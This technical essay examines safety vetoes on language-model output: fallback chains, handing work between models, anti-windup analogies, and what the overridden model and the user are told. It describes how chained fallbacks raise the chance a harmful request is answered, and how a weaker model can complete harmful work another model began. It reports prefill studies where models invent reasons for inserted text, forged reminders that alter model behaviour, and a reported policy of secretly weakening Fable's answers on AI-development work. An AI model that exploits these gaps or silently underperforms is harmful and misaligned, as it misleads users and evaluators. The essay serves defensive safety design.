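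The filter also needs its own fallback. If none of 40 candidate tokens passes, it uses the one with the highest score, even though that token failed the check. This happened in 68% of replies at the strictest setting in the table, and in about 5% at the 45% limit. The system can instead go back and rewrite the text from an earlier point. *RBCBF*, a method that chooses where to go back by adding up risk over the whole text, is motivated by the observation that rewriting tends to lower quality or let the same violation recur.

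For text, "minimal" can therefore mean removing the least probability, leaving the most replies untouched, or staying closest to the original meaning. Einbinder and colleagues report the last two, measuring meaning with a separate model that turns each reply into a list of numbers. None of the three directly measures whether the user can still do what they came to do. Filters that work on hidden states have the same problem, and Singh and colleagues state that their guarantees don't cover the behaviour of a deployed language model.

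### A safer answer, another model or a person

A safer completion replaces the whole reply with one that serves the same need. The parent can get first-aid steps and a helpline number without an explanation of toxicology. This works when the useful part of an answer can be separated from the dangerous part, as is often possible in emergencies but seldom in laboratory protocols. If the generator writes the replacement, the monitor has to check it too, because the same unverified model wrote the rejected reply. The operator also needs a stored reply to use if the replacement fails that check.

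A weaker model is a safe fallback against misuse if it can't do what the attacker wants. Anthropic sets its routing by model and category, so a flagged request may go to a less capable model or get no answer, depending on the risk. But designers must test what the fallback can do on the requests it will receive, with the tools it will have. In the tests after the Amazon report, for example, Opus 4.8 found the same software vulnerabilities as Fable 5.

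A fallback model that knows too little to help a poisoner may also know too little to help the parent, and most of the vetoes in the earlier example blocked harmless requests. Some users would rather rephrase their request than accept a weaker answer. Anthropic lets them turn off automatic switching in its apps. A block then pauses the conversation, and they can either edit the message or choose the weaker model.

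The opposite choice is to hand the request to a more careful model. ChatGPT's safety router passes some sensitive conversations to a model that OpenAI considers better suited to them. Anthropic's interface lets developers change the reasoning settings for the fallback attempt alone, so the second model could think longer than the first. Longer thinking may help with a request that is complicated but clear, but it can't tell the nurse from the poisoner when both send the same words.

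A human can obtain facts from outside the conversation, for example by phoning the hospital where the nurse claims to work. But reviewing the roughly 5,100 vetoes in the earlier example would take 255 hours at three minutes each. People also become less attentive when they review too much, as happened with the approval prompts in Claude Code. Human review therefore suits rare, high-stakes actions that can wait, such as a large payment. For urgent cases, the system needs something to send while the user waits for a person.

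### When the fallback fails too

Even a well-chosen fallback may not answer. Anthropic's apps switch models by default, but developers who build on its models have to turn fallback on. Until they do, a veto leaves their users with a refusal. They can accept the model that Anthropic recommends for each category or name up to three of their own from a permitted list. The system tries these in order until one answers. Anthropic documents several ways this can go wrong:

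- **Every model declines.** The user gets the last model's refusal.
- **The category has no fallback.** Requests for the model's internal reasoning are an example, and an innocent prompt can trigger this category by asking for output with a field called "reasoning". Anthropic advises developers to change the prompt instead of retrying.
- **The fallback is overloaded or has reached its rate limit**, the maximum number of requests it accepts in a given time. The system then skips the attempt and returns the earlier refusal, with the name of a model to try directly.
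- **The request takes a path without a fallback.** Automatic fallback on Anthropic's servers doesn't cover requests that developers submit in batches. An agent's setting also doesn't carry over to other model calls that its tools make.

A fallback model's usual refusal rate is a poor predictor of how often it will refuse after a veto, because every request it receives has just triggered a classifier. Suppose each of three fallbacks refuses 20% of the harmless requests that the monitor has vetoed. If they refuse independently, 0.8% of these requests go unanswered. If they all refuse the same ones, 20% go unanswered, and the second and third models add nothing.

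A longer chain also makes a harmful request more likely to be answered, because the system tries each model until one answers. If each of the three models would answer 5% of harmful requests and their errors are independent, up to 14% get an answer. Adding a model to improve service is therefore also a safety decision, and the list of permitted models limits the risk only to the extent that each model on it is safe for that category.

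Capacity is a less obvious weakness, because the fallback may be almost idle on a normal day. Its load depends on how many conversations switch and how long they stay:

fallback requests per minute = newly vetoed conversations per minute × requests each one then sends to the fallback

After a veto on Anthropic's servers, later requests in the conversation usually go straight to the fallback for about an hour. If five conversations a minute switch to the fallback and each sends it ten requests, it must handle 50 requests a minute, although the monitor's log shows only five new vetoes. If a disease outbreak makes many people ask about viruses and 50 conversations a minute switch, the load rises to 500 requests a minute. A fallback that can handle only 100 would leave four in five of those requests unanswered.

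A classifier update can cause the same surge, since it changes the veto rate for everyone at once. The operator should estimate the new rate on recorded traffic before releasing an update, and set the fallback's limit for the worst plausible hour instead of the average one. Spare capacity on the generator doesn't help, because each model has its own limit. If the fallback runs, a vetoed request counts against both models' limits.

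Ordinary monitoring can miss such a failure. The developer's software receives a refusal as a successful response, so a dashboard that counts errors shows no problem while users get nothing. Anthropic advises developers to record every refusal and every answer from a fallback, and to set an alert on the gap between the two counts.

The chain always ends with a fixed message. Operators tend to write that message for someone who asked for something forbidden. In the outbreak, most people who receive it will have asked a reasonable question at a busy time, so it should tell them whether to try again and where to get urgent help.

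## Hand over the conversation without breaking it

A fallback with plenty of capacity can still answer badly if it takes over partway through a task. The generator may have written half a paragraph, promised a table at the end and requested a file edit that hasn't run yet. Control engineers handle a similar problem, replacing one controller with another, by preparing the second controller before it takes over.

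### Bumpless transfer

Engineers call this practice *bumpless transfer*. *Practical Active Disturbance Rejection Control* (2019) defines it as keeping the control signal from jumping when someone switches a machine from manual to automatic control, swaps one controller for another, or changes a controller's settings while it runs.

The jumps happen because a PID controller, the most common industrial type, keeps a running sum of past errors, which are the gaps between the desired and actual measurements. If an operator runs the machine by hand while the controller idles, the sum keeps growing even though the controller can't correct the error. For example, if the operator has a valve 40% open and the sum has grown until the controller would command 90%, the valve lurches open when the controller takes over.

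MathWorks' *Bumpless Control Transfer Between Manual and PID Control* simulates the remedy. Until the switch, the idle controller runs in a *tracking mode* that corrects its stored sum *I*:

d*I*/d*t* = *K*ᵢ*e* + *K*ₜ(*u*_live − *u*_idle)

Here *e* is the error, *u*_live is the signal that reaches the machine, and *u*_idle is the signal the idle controller would send. *K*ᵢ and *K*ₜ are constants the engineer chooses. When the two signals differ, the last term pulls the sum towards the value at which they agree. After the switch, the controller's own signal is the live one, so the term disappears. Tracking keeps the machine's output smooth through the switch, whereas without it the output swings far from its target.

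Other designs set the incoming controller's memory at the moment of the switch. *H∞ Loop-shaping for Power Tracking Control of Wind Turbines* (2025) describes two controllers, one that extracts as much power as possible and one that follows a power target. When the turbine switches between them, the software gives the incoming controller the internal state that best fits the real past inputs and outputs.

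A third approach, used in *A decentralized scalable approach to voltage control of DC islanded microgrids* (2015), is to delay the switch until the two control signals are similar. A safety monitor can't wait for that, because it intervenes when the generator and the fallback ought to act differently. Auto GCAS doesn't match the pilot's last command either, because continuing to follow it would crash the aircraft. After a veto, the designer wants the forbidden part of the output to change abruptly and the rest to continue as before.

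### The state of a conversation

A conversation has several kinds of state, whereas a controller's memory may be a few numbers. Some kinds exist only in the generator's hidden reasoning, the text a model writes for itself before it answers. The table shows what happens to each kind when a monitor stops Fable partway through a streamed reply and Anthropic's servers pass the request to Opus.

| Part of the state | Example | What reaches the fallback |
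|---|---|---|
| Visible text | The first half of an answer | All of it |
| Hidden reasoning | Why the generator ruled out one explanation | None of it |
| Pending tool calls | A file edit that hasn't run | None of them |
| Plans | Three more files to change | Only what the generator wrote in visible text |
| Promises | "I'll add a vegetarian option at the end" | The words, but the fallback may not keep the promise |
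| Tone | Short, informal replies | Whatever the fallback picks up from the text |

Copying a model's internal state is the closest equivalent to setting a controller's memory directly. As a language model reads a conversation, it stores intermediate results in a *KV cache* to avoid processing the same text again. *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families* (2026) converts one model's cache into a form that a related model can use. The experiment switched back and forth between two Qwen3 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, over 100 conversations of about 15 turns each. When the smaller model handed over to the larger, the accuracy gap relative to the larger model working alone grew by 1.7 percentage points between the first turn and the tenth. In the other direction, the gap grew by 0.33 points per turn.

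That method saves computing time and works between closely related models. Its drawback for a safety handover is that the cache would also carry over whatever the generator had computed from the vetoed material.

### From Fable to Opus

Suppose a student uses an app built on Fable and asks how three antiviral drugs work. Fable searches the web and starts to answer, and a biology classifier stops it in the second paragraph. The app streams its replies and has fallback turned on. According to Anthropic, the handover then goes like this:

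1. The server closes the unfinished paragraph and inserts a marker, which names both models and gives the category of the refusal.
2. Opus receives the conversation and the text Fable had written so far, and continues from there. It doesn't receive Fable's reasoning, or the search results from the interrupted reply.
3. The student gets one answer by two models. The start of the stream has already named Fable as the author, so an app that reads only that field will credit Fable with Opus's half.
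4. When the student asks a follow-up question, the app sends the text and the marker back to the server. It leaves out the reasoning that came before the marker, along with any call to one of the app's own tools. A search that ran on Anthropic's servers stays in if it has a result.

The second step can produce odd answers. For example, if Fable had written "The second of these studies found", Opus has to finish the sentence without being able to see the study. The search results are back in the conversation on the next turn.

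If the app waits for the complete reply instead of streaming it, the server responds to the same veto by removing Fable's two paragraphs, and Opus answers the question from the beginning. The student never learns that there was an earlier attempt, but the developer pays for both. If the developer hasn't turned on fallback, Anthropic advises discarding the partial text. Whether the two paragraphs are kept or discarded therefore depends on settings the student doesn't know about.

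The app keeps sending the reasoning from earlier turns, but no permitted fallback can read the reasoning of the model that refused, as Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains. The server skips that reasoning when Opus answers, and Fable can read it again if the conversation returns to Fable. Anthropic's *Release notes* describe the same one-way rule for Fable 5.2, which can use other models' reasoning but whose own reasoning is dropped whenever a conversation moves to another model.

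### A half-finished edit

The missing reasoning matters most when an agent has already changed something. For example, Fable might be debugging an online shop that sometimes charges customers twice. It finds that after a timeout the program retries the payment with a new ID, so the bank treats the retry as a second purchase. It plans to make every part of the program supply an ID and reuse it for retries, but the plan exists only in its reasoning. Fable changes the payment function to require an ID, then turns to the three other files that use the function. Before it can edit the first one, a cybersecurity classifier stops it because a test file Fable has just read contains a simulated attack.

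Opus 4.8 takes over with the customer's bug report, the finished edit and a test run in which the three other files now fail. It doesn't have the plan or the pending edit. The quickest way to make the tests pass is to make the ID optional and generate a new one whenever it is missing, but then the shop would go back to charging customers twice.

Fable might have prevented this with one visible sentence, such as "Retries must reuse the payment ID, so I'm making it compulsory and will update the three callers next."

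KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, measured the effect of this kind of loss. They had a Qwen model start on 75 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems with automatic tests, and interrupted it at points such as the first edit or the first edit after a failed test. This gave 181 half-finished tasks. A second model then took over each one with the same files but different amounts of information about the earlier work. The table counts steps, which include both the model's actions and the results from its tools.

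| Second model | Median steps: files only | Files and structured notes | Files and full record | Solved: files only | Files and structured notes | Files and full record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 99 | 55 | 41 | 46.4% | 50.8% | 52.5% |
| Gemma | 49 | 39 | 21 | 42.5% | 43.6% | 49.2% |
| Devstral | 175 | 125 | 73 | 34.3% | 44.8% | 49.2% |

The full record more than halved the work for all three models. It raised the share of solved tasks less, by 6 to 15 percentage points, and the gains from notes were too small to rule out chance, except with Devstral. Missing context added the most work when the second model took over after a failed test. A model with only the files then took a median of 122 to 191 steps, because the files don't show what the first model tested, what failed or why it then changed the code.

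### Experiments on switching models

Most research on switching models concerns cost, with companies starting a task on a powerful model and finishing it on a cheaper one, or the reverse. None of the experiments here switched because of a safety veto, which may stop a model mid-sentence and happens mostly in conversations about sensitive subjects. These experiments are still the best available evidence on how well one model continues another's work.

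*The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of them, with 58,000 attempts at the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The researchers paired a stronger and a weaker model from each of two companies and switched from one to the other after a set number of steps. They used seven settings, ranging from the number of steps within which the first model, working alone, finishes 5% of tasks of similar difficulty to the number within which it finishes half. The second model always got the edited files. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, and the first two columns come closest to a move from Fable to Opus.

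| What the second model received | Opus 4.7 to Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol to Luna | Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.6 Luna to Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No switch, weaker model only | 54.6 | 63.6 | 60.7 | 58.7 |
| Edited files only | 60.9 | 75.4 | 72.4 | 79.7 |
| Files and a summary by the first model | 66.8 | 79.8 | 71.8 | 68.8 |
| Files and a summary by the second model | 63.7 | 80.4 | 69.6 | 68.8 |
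| Files and the full record | 65.6 | 81.0 | 69.2 | 67.5 |
| No switch, stronger model only | 75.8 | 85.8 | 79.2 | 83.7 |

When a weaker model took over from a stronger one, it did better with the stronger model's record or a summary of it. Without either, Haiku needed 1.6 times as many steps as with a summary from Opus, and Luna needed twice as many. When a stronger model took over from a weaker one, it did better without the record, apparently because it repeated mistakes from the record when it had it. Designers should therefore consider passing on less of the record if vetoed requests go to a stronger model rather than a weaker one.

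The full record in this experiment included the first model's reasoning. In a real handover from Fable to Opus, the fallback gets more than the edited files but doesn't get Fable's reasoning, and nobody has published a measurement of that case.

Chat may also be harder than programming for a weaker model that takes over. In the programming tasks, the full problem was known from the start. Ganz and colleagues also tried 535 tasks in which the user's requirements arrived over several turns. On these, the weaker Claude model recovered only 31% of the gap in quality between the two models, compared with 50% in programming, because it had to handle the last, decisive requirements alone.

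Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, studied ordinary conversations using nine models from several companies. They had one model write every reply except the last and a second model write the last, then compared the result with a conversation that the second model had written throughout. They ran two tests with 200 conversations each. One asked questions about a passage of text, and the other added instructions turn by turn, such as a required keyword or a length limit.

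About a quarter of the 72 possible switches significantly changed the result in each test, compared with about four expected by chance. In the test with added instructions, the effects ranged from a loss of 8 percentage points to a gain of 13. The largest gain came when GPT-5 nano, a small model, took over from Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 nano apparently copied the format of the earlier replies, which already followed the instructions.

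Khraishi and colleagues found that they could explain 70% of the variation in one test and 74% in the other with a simple sum:

Δ(*A* → *B*) = *μ* + *α*(*A*) + *β*(*B*) + *ε*

Δ is the effect of switching from model *A* to model *B*, and *μ* is the average effect of a switch. *α* measures how much a model's text helps or harms the next model, *β* measures how well a model handles text it didn't write, and *ε* is the remainder. An operator with ten models could estimate the risk of all 90 switches from 20 scores, then test the worst pairs directly. But the *β* scores varied a lot between the two tests, so an operator should measure them on its own kind of traffic.

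In the passage test, the second model also sometimes relied on the first model's earlier answers without checking them against the passage, which it still had. A smooth handover can therefore preserve a mistake that the second model would have corrected if it had started fresh.

### How much the lost reasoning matters

In experiments on single models, deleting a model's earlier reasoning and leaving everything else lowered scores by widely varying amounts. MiniMax (2025), a Chinese AI company, reported that its M2 model scored 87 on a test of customer-service tasks with its earlier reasoning and 64 without it. On SWE-bench Verified, the scores were 69.4 with it and 67.2 without it. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found gains of roughly 2% to 5% from keeping the reasoning in conversations with tools.

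Other work found little benefit from keeping the reasoning. In *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026), programming agents generally solved as many tasks after losing their reasoning, but losing the output of their tools did much more harm. When the software deleted half of the tool output piecemeal, 67 of one agent's runs got stuck in loops, compared with two to five when nothing was missing. Keeping the reasoning can even hurt in open-ended conversation. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) reports that a Qwen model scored lower on three of four tests, including emotional support, when it kept its earlier reasoning, and higher only in bargaining.

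Such results suggest that the effect depends on both the task and the model. *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* (2026) makes the second claim in its title. An operator can test its own generator by deleting old reasoning from recorded tasks and rerunning them.

Handing the reasoning to a different model may not help. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, gave ten open models the first part of a stronger model's correct reasoning on maths problems they could almost never solve alone. No model then solved more than 9.2% of the problems that all ten found too hard. In a second test, with 15 models, Li and Goyal interrupted a model's own reasoning on a problem it could solve and inserted reasoning about an unrelated one. The models recovered 74.9% of the time in maths and 59.1% in programming. The best model at maths, AM-Thinking-32B, recovered only 33.4% of the time,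 while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4% of the time. A high score on ordinary tests is therefore weak evidence that a fallback model can continue another model's unfinished reasoning.

### What users notice

A bug in Claude Code showed how losing a model's reasoning affects users. Anthropic had meant to clear old reasoning once, when someone resumed a session after more than an hour, but from 26 March to 10 April 2026 the bug cleared it again at every later turn. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Claude kept working but with less and less memory of why it had chosen its actions. Users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Anthropic took more than a week to find the bug, partly because it only affected resumed sessions and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce.

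The experiments above used the same model throughout, so switching to a different model could cause further problems. The new model might contradict the old one. If Fable recommended a lower dose because of something the user said about their kidneys, but gave that reason only in its hidden reasoning, Opus might recommend the standard dose two messages later. The tone might also change suddenly, for example from short, friendly replies to formal paragraphs with headings. The experiments measured correct answers and followed instructions, so they provide little evidence of how often tone changes or how much users mind.

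The most visible symptom is an answer that vanishes partway through. This happens when an app shows text as it arrives, deletes it after a veto and starts again with the fallback. At 60 tokens a second, a veto after 300 tokens removes five seconds of text that the user may have half read. This will annoy someone following a recipe, but someone following first-aid instructions may not know whether the deleted steps were wrong.

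### Notes, restarts and markers

Structured notes are the closest equivalent to a controller in tracking mode. KC and Budathoki used a form with fixed fields for what had changed, what the tests had found, what was still uncertain, what to check and what might need undoing. Software filled in some fields, such as the changed files and the last test command, from the logs, and the first model wrote the rest. In the payment example, the field for unfinished work would list the three files.

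The system has to keep these notes up to date as the work goes on, because a summary written by the generator after a veto might repeat what the monitor had just stopped. The monitor should check the notes too, for the same reason. In KC and Budathoki's experiment, notes added roughly 3,000 characters to the second model's first prompt, while the full record added about 80,000. But notes can leave out something crucial, and the second model may trust them too much. Gemma solved slightly fewer unfinished tasks with notes than without. KC and Budathoki had told every model to treat the notes as historical evidence and check them against the files, which is a sensible instruction for any fallback.

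Restarting the turn means the fallback answers the user's last message from the beginning, as it does when an app doesn't stream. One model then writes the whole answer in one tone, and the partial text can't mislead it. For a short chat reply, restarting adds a few seconds' delay. When the second model was the stronger one, restarting also solved more programming tasks than continuing from the first model's record, but it saved money with only one of the two model pairs. Opus 4.7 solved 79.2% of tasks from a fresh start, at an average cost of $0.90 including Haiku's abandoned work, compared with 69.2% at $1.61 when it continued from Haiku's full record. With the GPT models, a fresh start solved 83.7% instead of 67.5% but cost $0.51 instead of $0.36.

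Restarting is riskier for an agent because its earlier actions have already taken effect. If the agent has booked a flight and the fallback starts again without a record of the booking, the fallback may book a second seat. The rule about pending tool calls is safe only if the app waits for the end of the reply before running any of its own tools. If the app runs each call as soon as it arrives, it may send an email and then drop the call from the history, so the fallback may send the email again. The operator should keep a log of completed actions outside the conversation and give it to the fallback after every switch.

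A marker at the boundary adds almost no overhead. It lets the app label each part of an answer correctly and lets an auditor find every handover in the logs, but it doesn't restore a lost plan. Developers have to keep Anthropic's marker in place, since the server can reject a later request that omits or moves it. Khraishi and colleagues advise operators to record which model wrote each turn and to watch the first turns after a switch. They also suggest adding a short instruction for the incoming model, but they didn't test one.

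### Carrying the vetoed content forward

All these remedies have to balance continuity against safety. Suppose Fable has written three steps of a dangerous laboratory procedure when the classifier fires. In a streaming app, Opus receives those steps as the beginning of its own answer. Opus may refuse to continue, and it has its own safeguards. But Khraishi and colleagues found that models tend to stay consistent with text they inherit. No published experiment shows how often a fallback model completes a harmful answer that another model began.

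Inherited work also makes the fallback more capable, which weakens one of the main reasons for trusting it. In the experiment by Ganz and colleagues, the weaker Claude model gained half of the stronger model's advantage when given the full record, and the weaker GPT model gained 79%. With only the edited files, they gained 28% and 53%. These were harmless programming tasks. If the same holds for writing malware, a weaker model that can't do the work alone might manage it by starting from the stronger model's half-finished attempt. From a safety standpoint, it helps that Opus can't read Fable's reasoning, even though this makes honest work harder.

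Most vetoes stop harmless requests, so always discarding the partial reply would inconvenience many people to hinder a few. The designer can instead choose by category. For subjects in which a few sentences could do serious harm, the fallback should restart from the user's message. For other subjects, it can continue the partial reply, preferably from the last paragraph that scored well below the threshold rather than from the word where the monitor stopped it.

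Deleting the flagged sentence may not be enough, because later text can repeat it or draw on it. Anthropic tells developers who remove secrets or injected instructions from a conversation to also delete all the model's reasoning after the point where the material first appeared. An operator can apply the same rule to a vetoed passage and extend it to notes, summaries and files that the generator wrote afterwards. The operator should still keep the record of completed actions, with any dangerous details removed, because the fallback will have less context and might otherwise book the second flight.

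## Decide what the overridden model and the user are told

After a veto, the generator and the user can have an incomplete record of what happened, as the fallback does. The generator may later resume a conversation in which another model wrote the last reply, and the user may get a different answer without knowing why. The designer decides how much to tell each of them. Control engineers have long faced a simpler version of this choice.

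### Integrator windup

Engineers call the unchecked growth of a PID controller's running sum *integrator windup*. It can also happen while the controller is on, if something else limits or replaces its commands.

Suppose a car's cruise control is set to 100 km/h, and a separate safety system holds the car at 80 km/h behind a lorry. In a simplified controller, the throttle command equals a stored sum of speed errors, which changes by 0.05 percentage points a second for every km/h of error. The sum is 40% when the safety system starts holding the car back. The error of 20 km/h adds one point a second, so the sum reaches 100% after a minute. When the lorry leaves the road, the controller opens the throttle fully. The sum starts to fall only once the car exceeds 100 km/h, and at 110 km/h it would take two minutes to return to 40%.

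*Anti-windup* designs prevent this by feeding back the command that reached the engine:

d*I*/d*t* = *K*ᵢ*e* + *K*ₜ(*u*_applied − *u*_requested)

This is the tracking equation for bumpless transfer, with the safety system's command in place of the live controller's. Suppose the safety system applies 30% throttle and *K*ₜ is 0.5 per second. The sum settles where the two terms cancel:

1 + 0.5 × (30 − *I*) = 0, so *I* = 32

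When the lorry leaves, the controller starts from 32% and the car speeds up gently. The controller gets no reason for the intervention and doesn't need one.

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) points out that in the classic Simplex design the backup keeps control permanently after a switch, so even this feedback is unnecessary. Feedback matters when the overridden controller can regain control, as Fable can.

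A language model's record of the past is its context, the text it receives at each turn. If the context leaves out an override, the next reply may start from a false premise. For example, if the monitor vetoes a shopping agent's proposed payment and the software doesn't record the veto, the agent might arrange delivery of an item it hasn't bought. Writing "payment not made" into the context is the equivalent of anti-windup.

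The comparison between a language model and a cruise controller fails in other ways. The controller's sum grows every second, but a model computes nothing between turns, so an error in its context grows only when later text builds on it. Anti-windup makes a precise correction, the difference between two numbers, whereas a model can ignore a written note or apply it too widely. A model, or a user who reads its replies, might also use the feedback to get round the safety system, which a cruise controller can't do.

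### What the generator finds after a veto

The generator's next reply depends on what the software put in its context. The table gives the likely error in each case.

| What the context contains | How it gets there | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The app drops the blocked exchange | The generator writes the vetoed content again, or gives a false answer when the user asks what happened |
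| A truncated answer | The app keeps the text it had already streamed | The generator completes the answer |
| A substitute | The fallback's reply or a fixed refusal appears as the assistant's own turn | The generator defends claims it never made, or invents a reason for the refusal |
| A stated reason | The software adds a note about the veto | The generator refuses harmless requests on related subjects, or tells the user where the boundary lies |

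A refusal written by the generator stays in the conversation as text. But when a classifier blocks a request before the generator produces any output, the reply is empty, so the generator's context on the next turn contains no record of the block.

Replies from a substitute model are harder to trace. Anthropic's handover marker is missing from later turns that go straight to Opus, because no model declined those turns. A conversation that returns to Fable may contain ten replies from Opus but only one marker. The developer's software can identify the other nine from a separate record of each attempt. But the generator can't use a marker or record made for software unless someone also puts the information into text that the generator reads.

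In its own apps, Anthropic instead gives the model a general notice in the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. The prompt in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) explains that people can switch models partway through a conversation, so earlier messages that claim to come from a different model may be accurate. This helps only when a message identifies the model that wrote it, and most replies don't.

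Under the same system prompt, once Fable has declined to reproduce song lyrics or a similar work, it must keep declining narrower or reworded requests for the rest of the conversation. A stricter rule applies after a child-safety refusal. Both rules make sense when Fable had good grounds to refuse, but if the software records a mistaken veto as Fable's own refusal, they could make Fable refuse every follow-up. This would be the closest thing to windup in a chat, though it is a prediction from the instructions, not an observed failure.

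### How models treat text they did not write

Researchers study this by *prefilling*, which means writing part of a model's reply, or a whole earlier reply, and letting the model continue from there. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic used this method in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). He gave Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked which word came to mind, but prefilled the reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he asked in the next turn whether the model had meant to say that, it usually answered that the word was an accident.

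Lindsey then repeated the test, but added the pattern that represents the forced word to the model's hidden states while it read the sentence. The model now accepted the word as intended more often, and made up an explanation for why it had come to mind. Adding the pattern after the forced reply had no similar effect. The model therefore seems to compare the text with what it had been about to write, instead of only judging whether the text makes sense.

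Although an ordinary veto doesn't tamper with hidden states, the experiment suggests that a generator may treat substituted text as its own if the text resembles what the generator would have written, and may then make up a reason for writing it.

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured how often models notice inserted text. They collected questions about everyday preferences, such as indie games or blockbusters, and kept those that a model answered the same way across seven rewordings. They then inserted text that argued for the opposite choice, and recorded whether the model returned to its usual answer and whether it flagged the text as foreign when asked. Claude Opus 4.5 flagged between 9% and 35% of the inserted texts, depending on where they were, and never flagged its own text. The table shows how often it returned to its usual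 answer without flagging the text, or flagged the text without returning to its usual answer.

| Inserted text | Flagged it but followed it | Returned to its usual answer without flagging it |
|---|---|---|
| The start of a visible reply | 28% | 12% |
| Reasoning before a reply | 11% | 25% |
| A whole earlier reply | 4% | 28% |

A whole earlier reply is the closest match to a fallback's answer, and Opus 4.5 flagged this kind of text least often, about 9% of the time. In roughly six cases out of ten, it neither flagged the reply nor changed its position. The start of a visible reply is more like a truncated answer. Opus 4.5 often recognised this text as foreign but continued in the same direction anyway, so recognition alone doesn't stop a generator from continuing text it didn't write.

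Differences in style mainly affected whether models flagged the text, and differences in preference mainly affected whether they returned to their usual answer. A fallback model from the same company may write in a similar style, which would make its replies harder for the generator to recognise.

Models also judged authorship by the wrong clues. Wang and colleagues asked several models whether they had written the model's side of recorded programming sessions. Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to say they had written the successful ones. Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing nearly all of them, including most of its own successful work. Opus 4.5 relied partly on hidden formatting tags that the test software had added to another model's messages. A generator that returns after a handover might therefore claim the fallback's working code as its own but deny writing its bugs, which would be a poor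 basis for deciding what to fix.

In another test, researchers replaced one reply in existing conversations and asked 14 models to continue. The models almost never remarked on the replacement unprompted, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did. Shocking content can prompt an objection. In one conversation, the inserted text had the assistant boast about committing fraud, and Opus 4.5 objected that it would not say such things. When asked about seriously harmful actions falsely attributed to it in sessions, Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of them. This test did not include harmful actions the model had really taken for comparison, so some of the 88% may reflect a tendency to disown anything bad.

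A generator can also react to text it didn't write without reporting it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) measures this reaction using *entropy*, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one next token and high when it spreads probability over many. Five open models each read replies to the same 20 prompts, written by themselves and by the others. Every model's entropy was lowest on its own text. The difference between its own text and other models' text was absent in models with about two billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion.

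A Llama model that was asked directly whether someone had prefilled its answer used a separate mechanism that ran only after the question. So if a model doesn't mention substituted text, an operator can't conclude that the text had no effect. The models tested were older and answered simple prompts, and their higher uncertainty doesn't show that their answers got worse.

Warning models in advance that some of their text may come from elsewhere helped them detect such text, but it also made them more likely to disown text they had written. Labeling the specific message should avoid this problem because the model doesn't have to guess. The label could read: "Opus 5 wrote the previous reply after a classifier flagged the request as biology."

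### Reminders before the answer

Anthropic's apps can also inform the generator before it answers. According to the Fable 5.1 system prompt, Anthropic may send the generator a reminder when a classifier fires or another condition is met. The six kinds of reminder include a cyber warning and an ethics reminder. The reminder for long conversations is added to the user's message.

A reminder leaves the generator to write the reply, so a false alarm does less harm than it would with a veto. If a classifier reacts to the word "virus" in a homework question, Fable can read the rest of the conversation and answer normally. But a reminder gives weaker protection, because a user who has already misled the generator may persuade it to ignore the warning. Reminders suit subjects where the generator's judgement is good and a single miss does limited damage.

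Any notice that arrives inside a user's message is easy to forge. For example, a user could type one that declares them a verified researcher. A version of the reminder instructions in Mintlify's *Injection Attempts*, an unofficial collection, states that Anthropic never sends reminders that loosen the model's restrictions. If the model follows this rule, a forged notice can't loosen them, but it can still do harm by making the model too cautious. For example, a fake cyber warning on a web page could make an agent stop work. Veto notices need the same rule, and software should place them where neither users nor web pages can write.

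An outsider can't fully check what a generator receives. According to Anthropic's *System Prompts*, the published prompts apply to its apps but not to developers who use the models directly. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, found that they also omit sections on tools, memory and ending conversations. His evidence was Claude's own description of its context. An auditor should therefore ask the operator for the exact text the generator receives after each kind of veto.

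### Fable's hidden limits on AI development

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, users could see when a cybersecurity or biology request went to the fallback. But when users asked for help with developing frontier language models, Anthropic briefly made Fable's answers less effective without telling them. These requests included building the systems that train such models and designing the chips they run on. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) drew attention to the policy on 10 June, with a long excerpt from Fable's *system card*, the 319-page document on the model's tests and safeguards.

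The stated aim was to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. Using Claude to develop competing models already broke Anthropic's terms, but the company argued that the terms alone would not stop those most willing to break them. According to a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic could modify the prompt, retrain a small part of the model's parameters, or use *steering vectors*, which are numbers added to the hidden states to push the model's behaviour in a chosen direction.

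Anthropic estimated in the original system card that these limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. That traffic would receive a deliberately weakened answer with no handover to another model. The launch announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, gives a separate figure of less than 5% for sessions in which Fable visibly handed over to Opus. One figure can't be subtracted from the other, because they count different events and are shares of different totals (traffic and sessions).

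The limits could also have affected a few customers far more often than average. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organisations, and each of these sent an average amount, about 30% of their requests would have received weakened answers. The true share was probably lower, because companies that build AI models tend to be heavy users.

Critics told Fortune that a tool should either do what someone asks or tell them that it won't. Researchers also objected that hidden limits could distort outside evaluations of the model (WinBuzzer, 2026). An evaluator who measured Fable's skill at machine-learning engineering would have tested a weakened model without knowing it.

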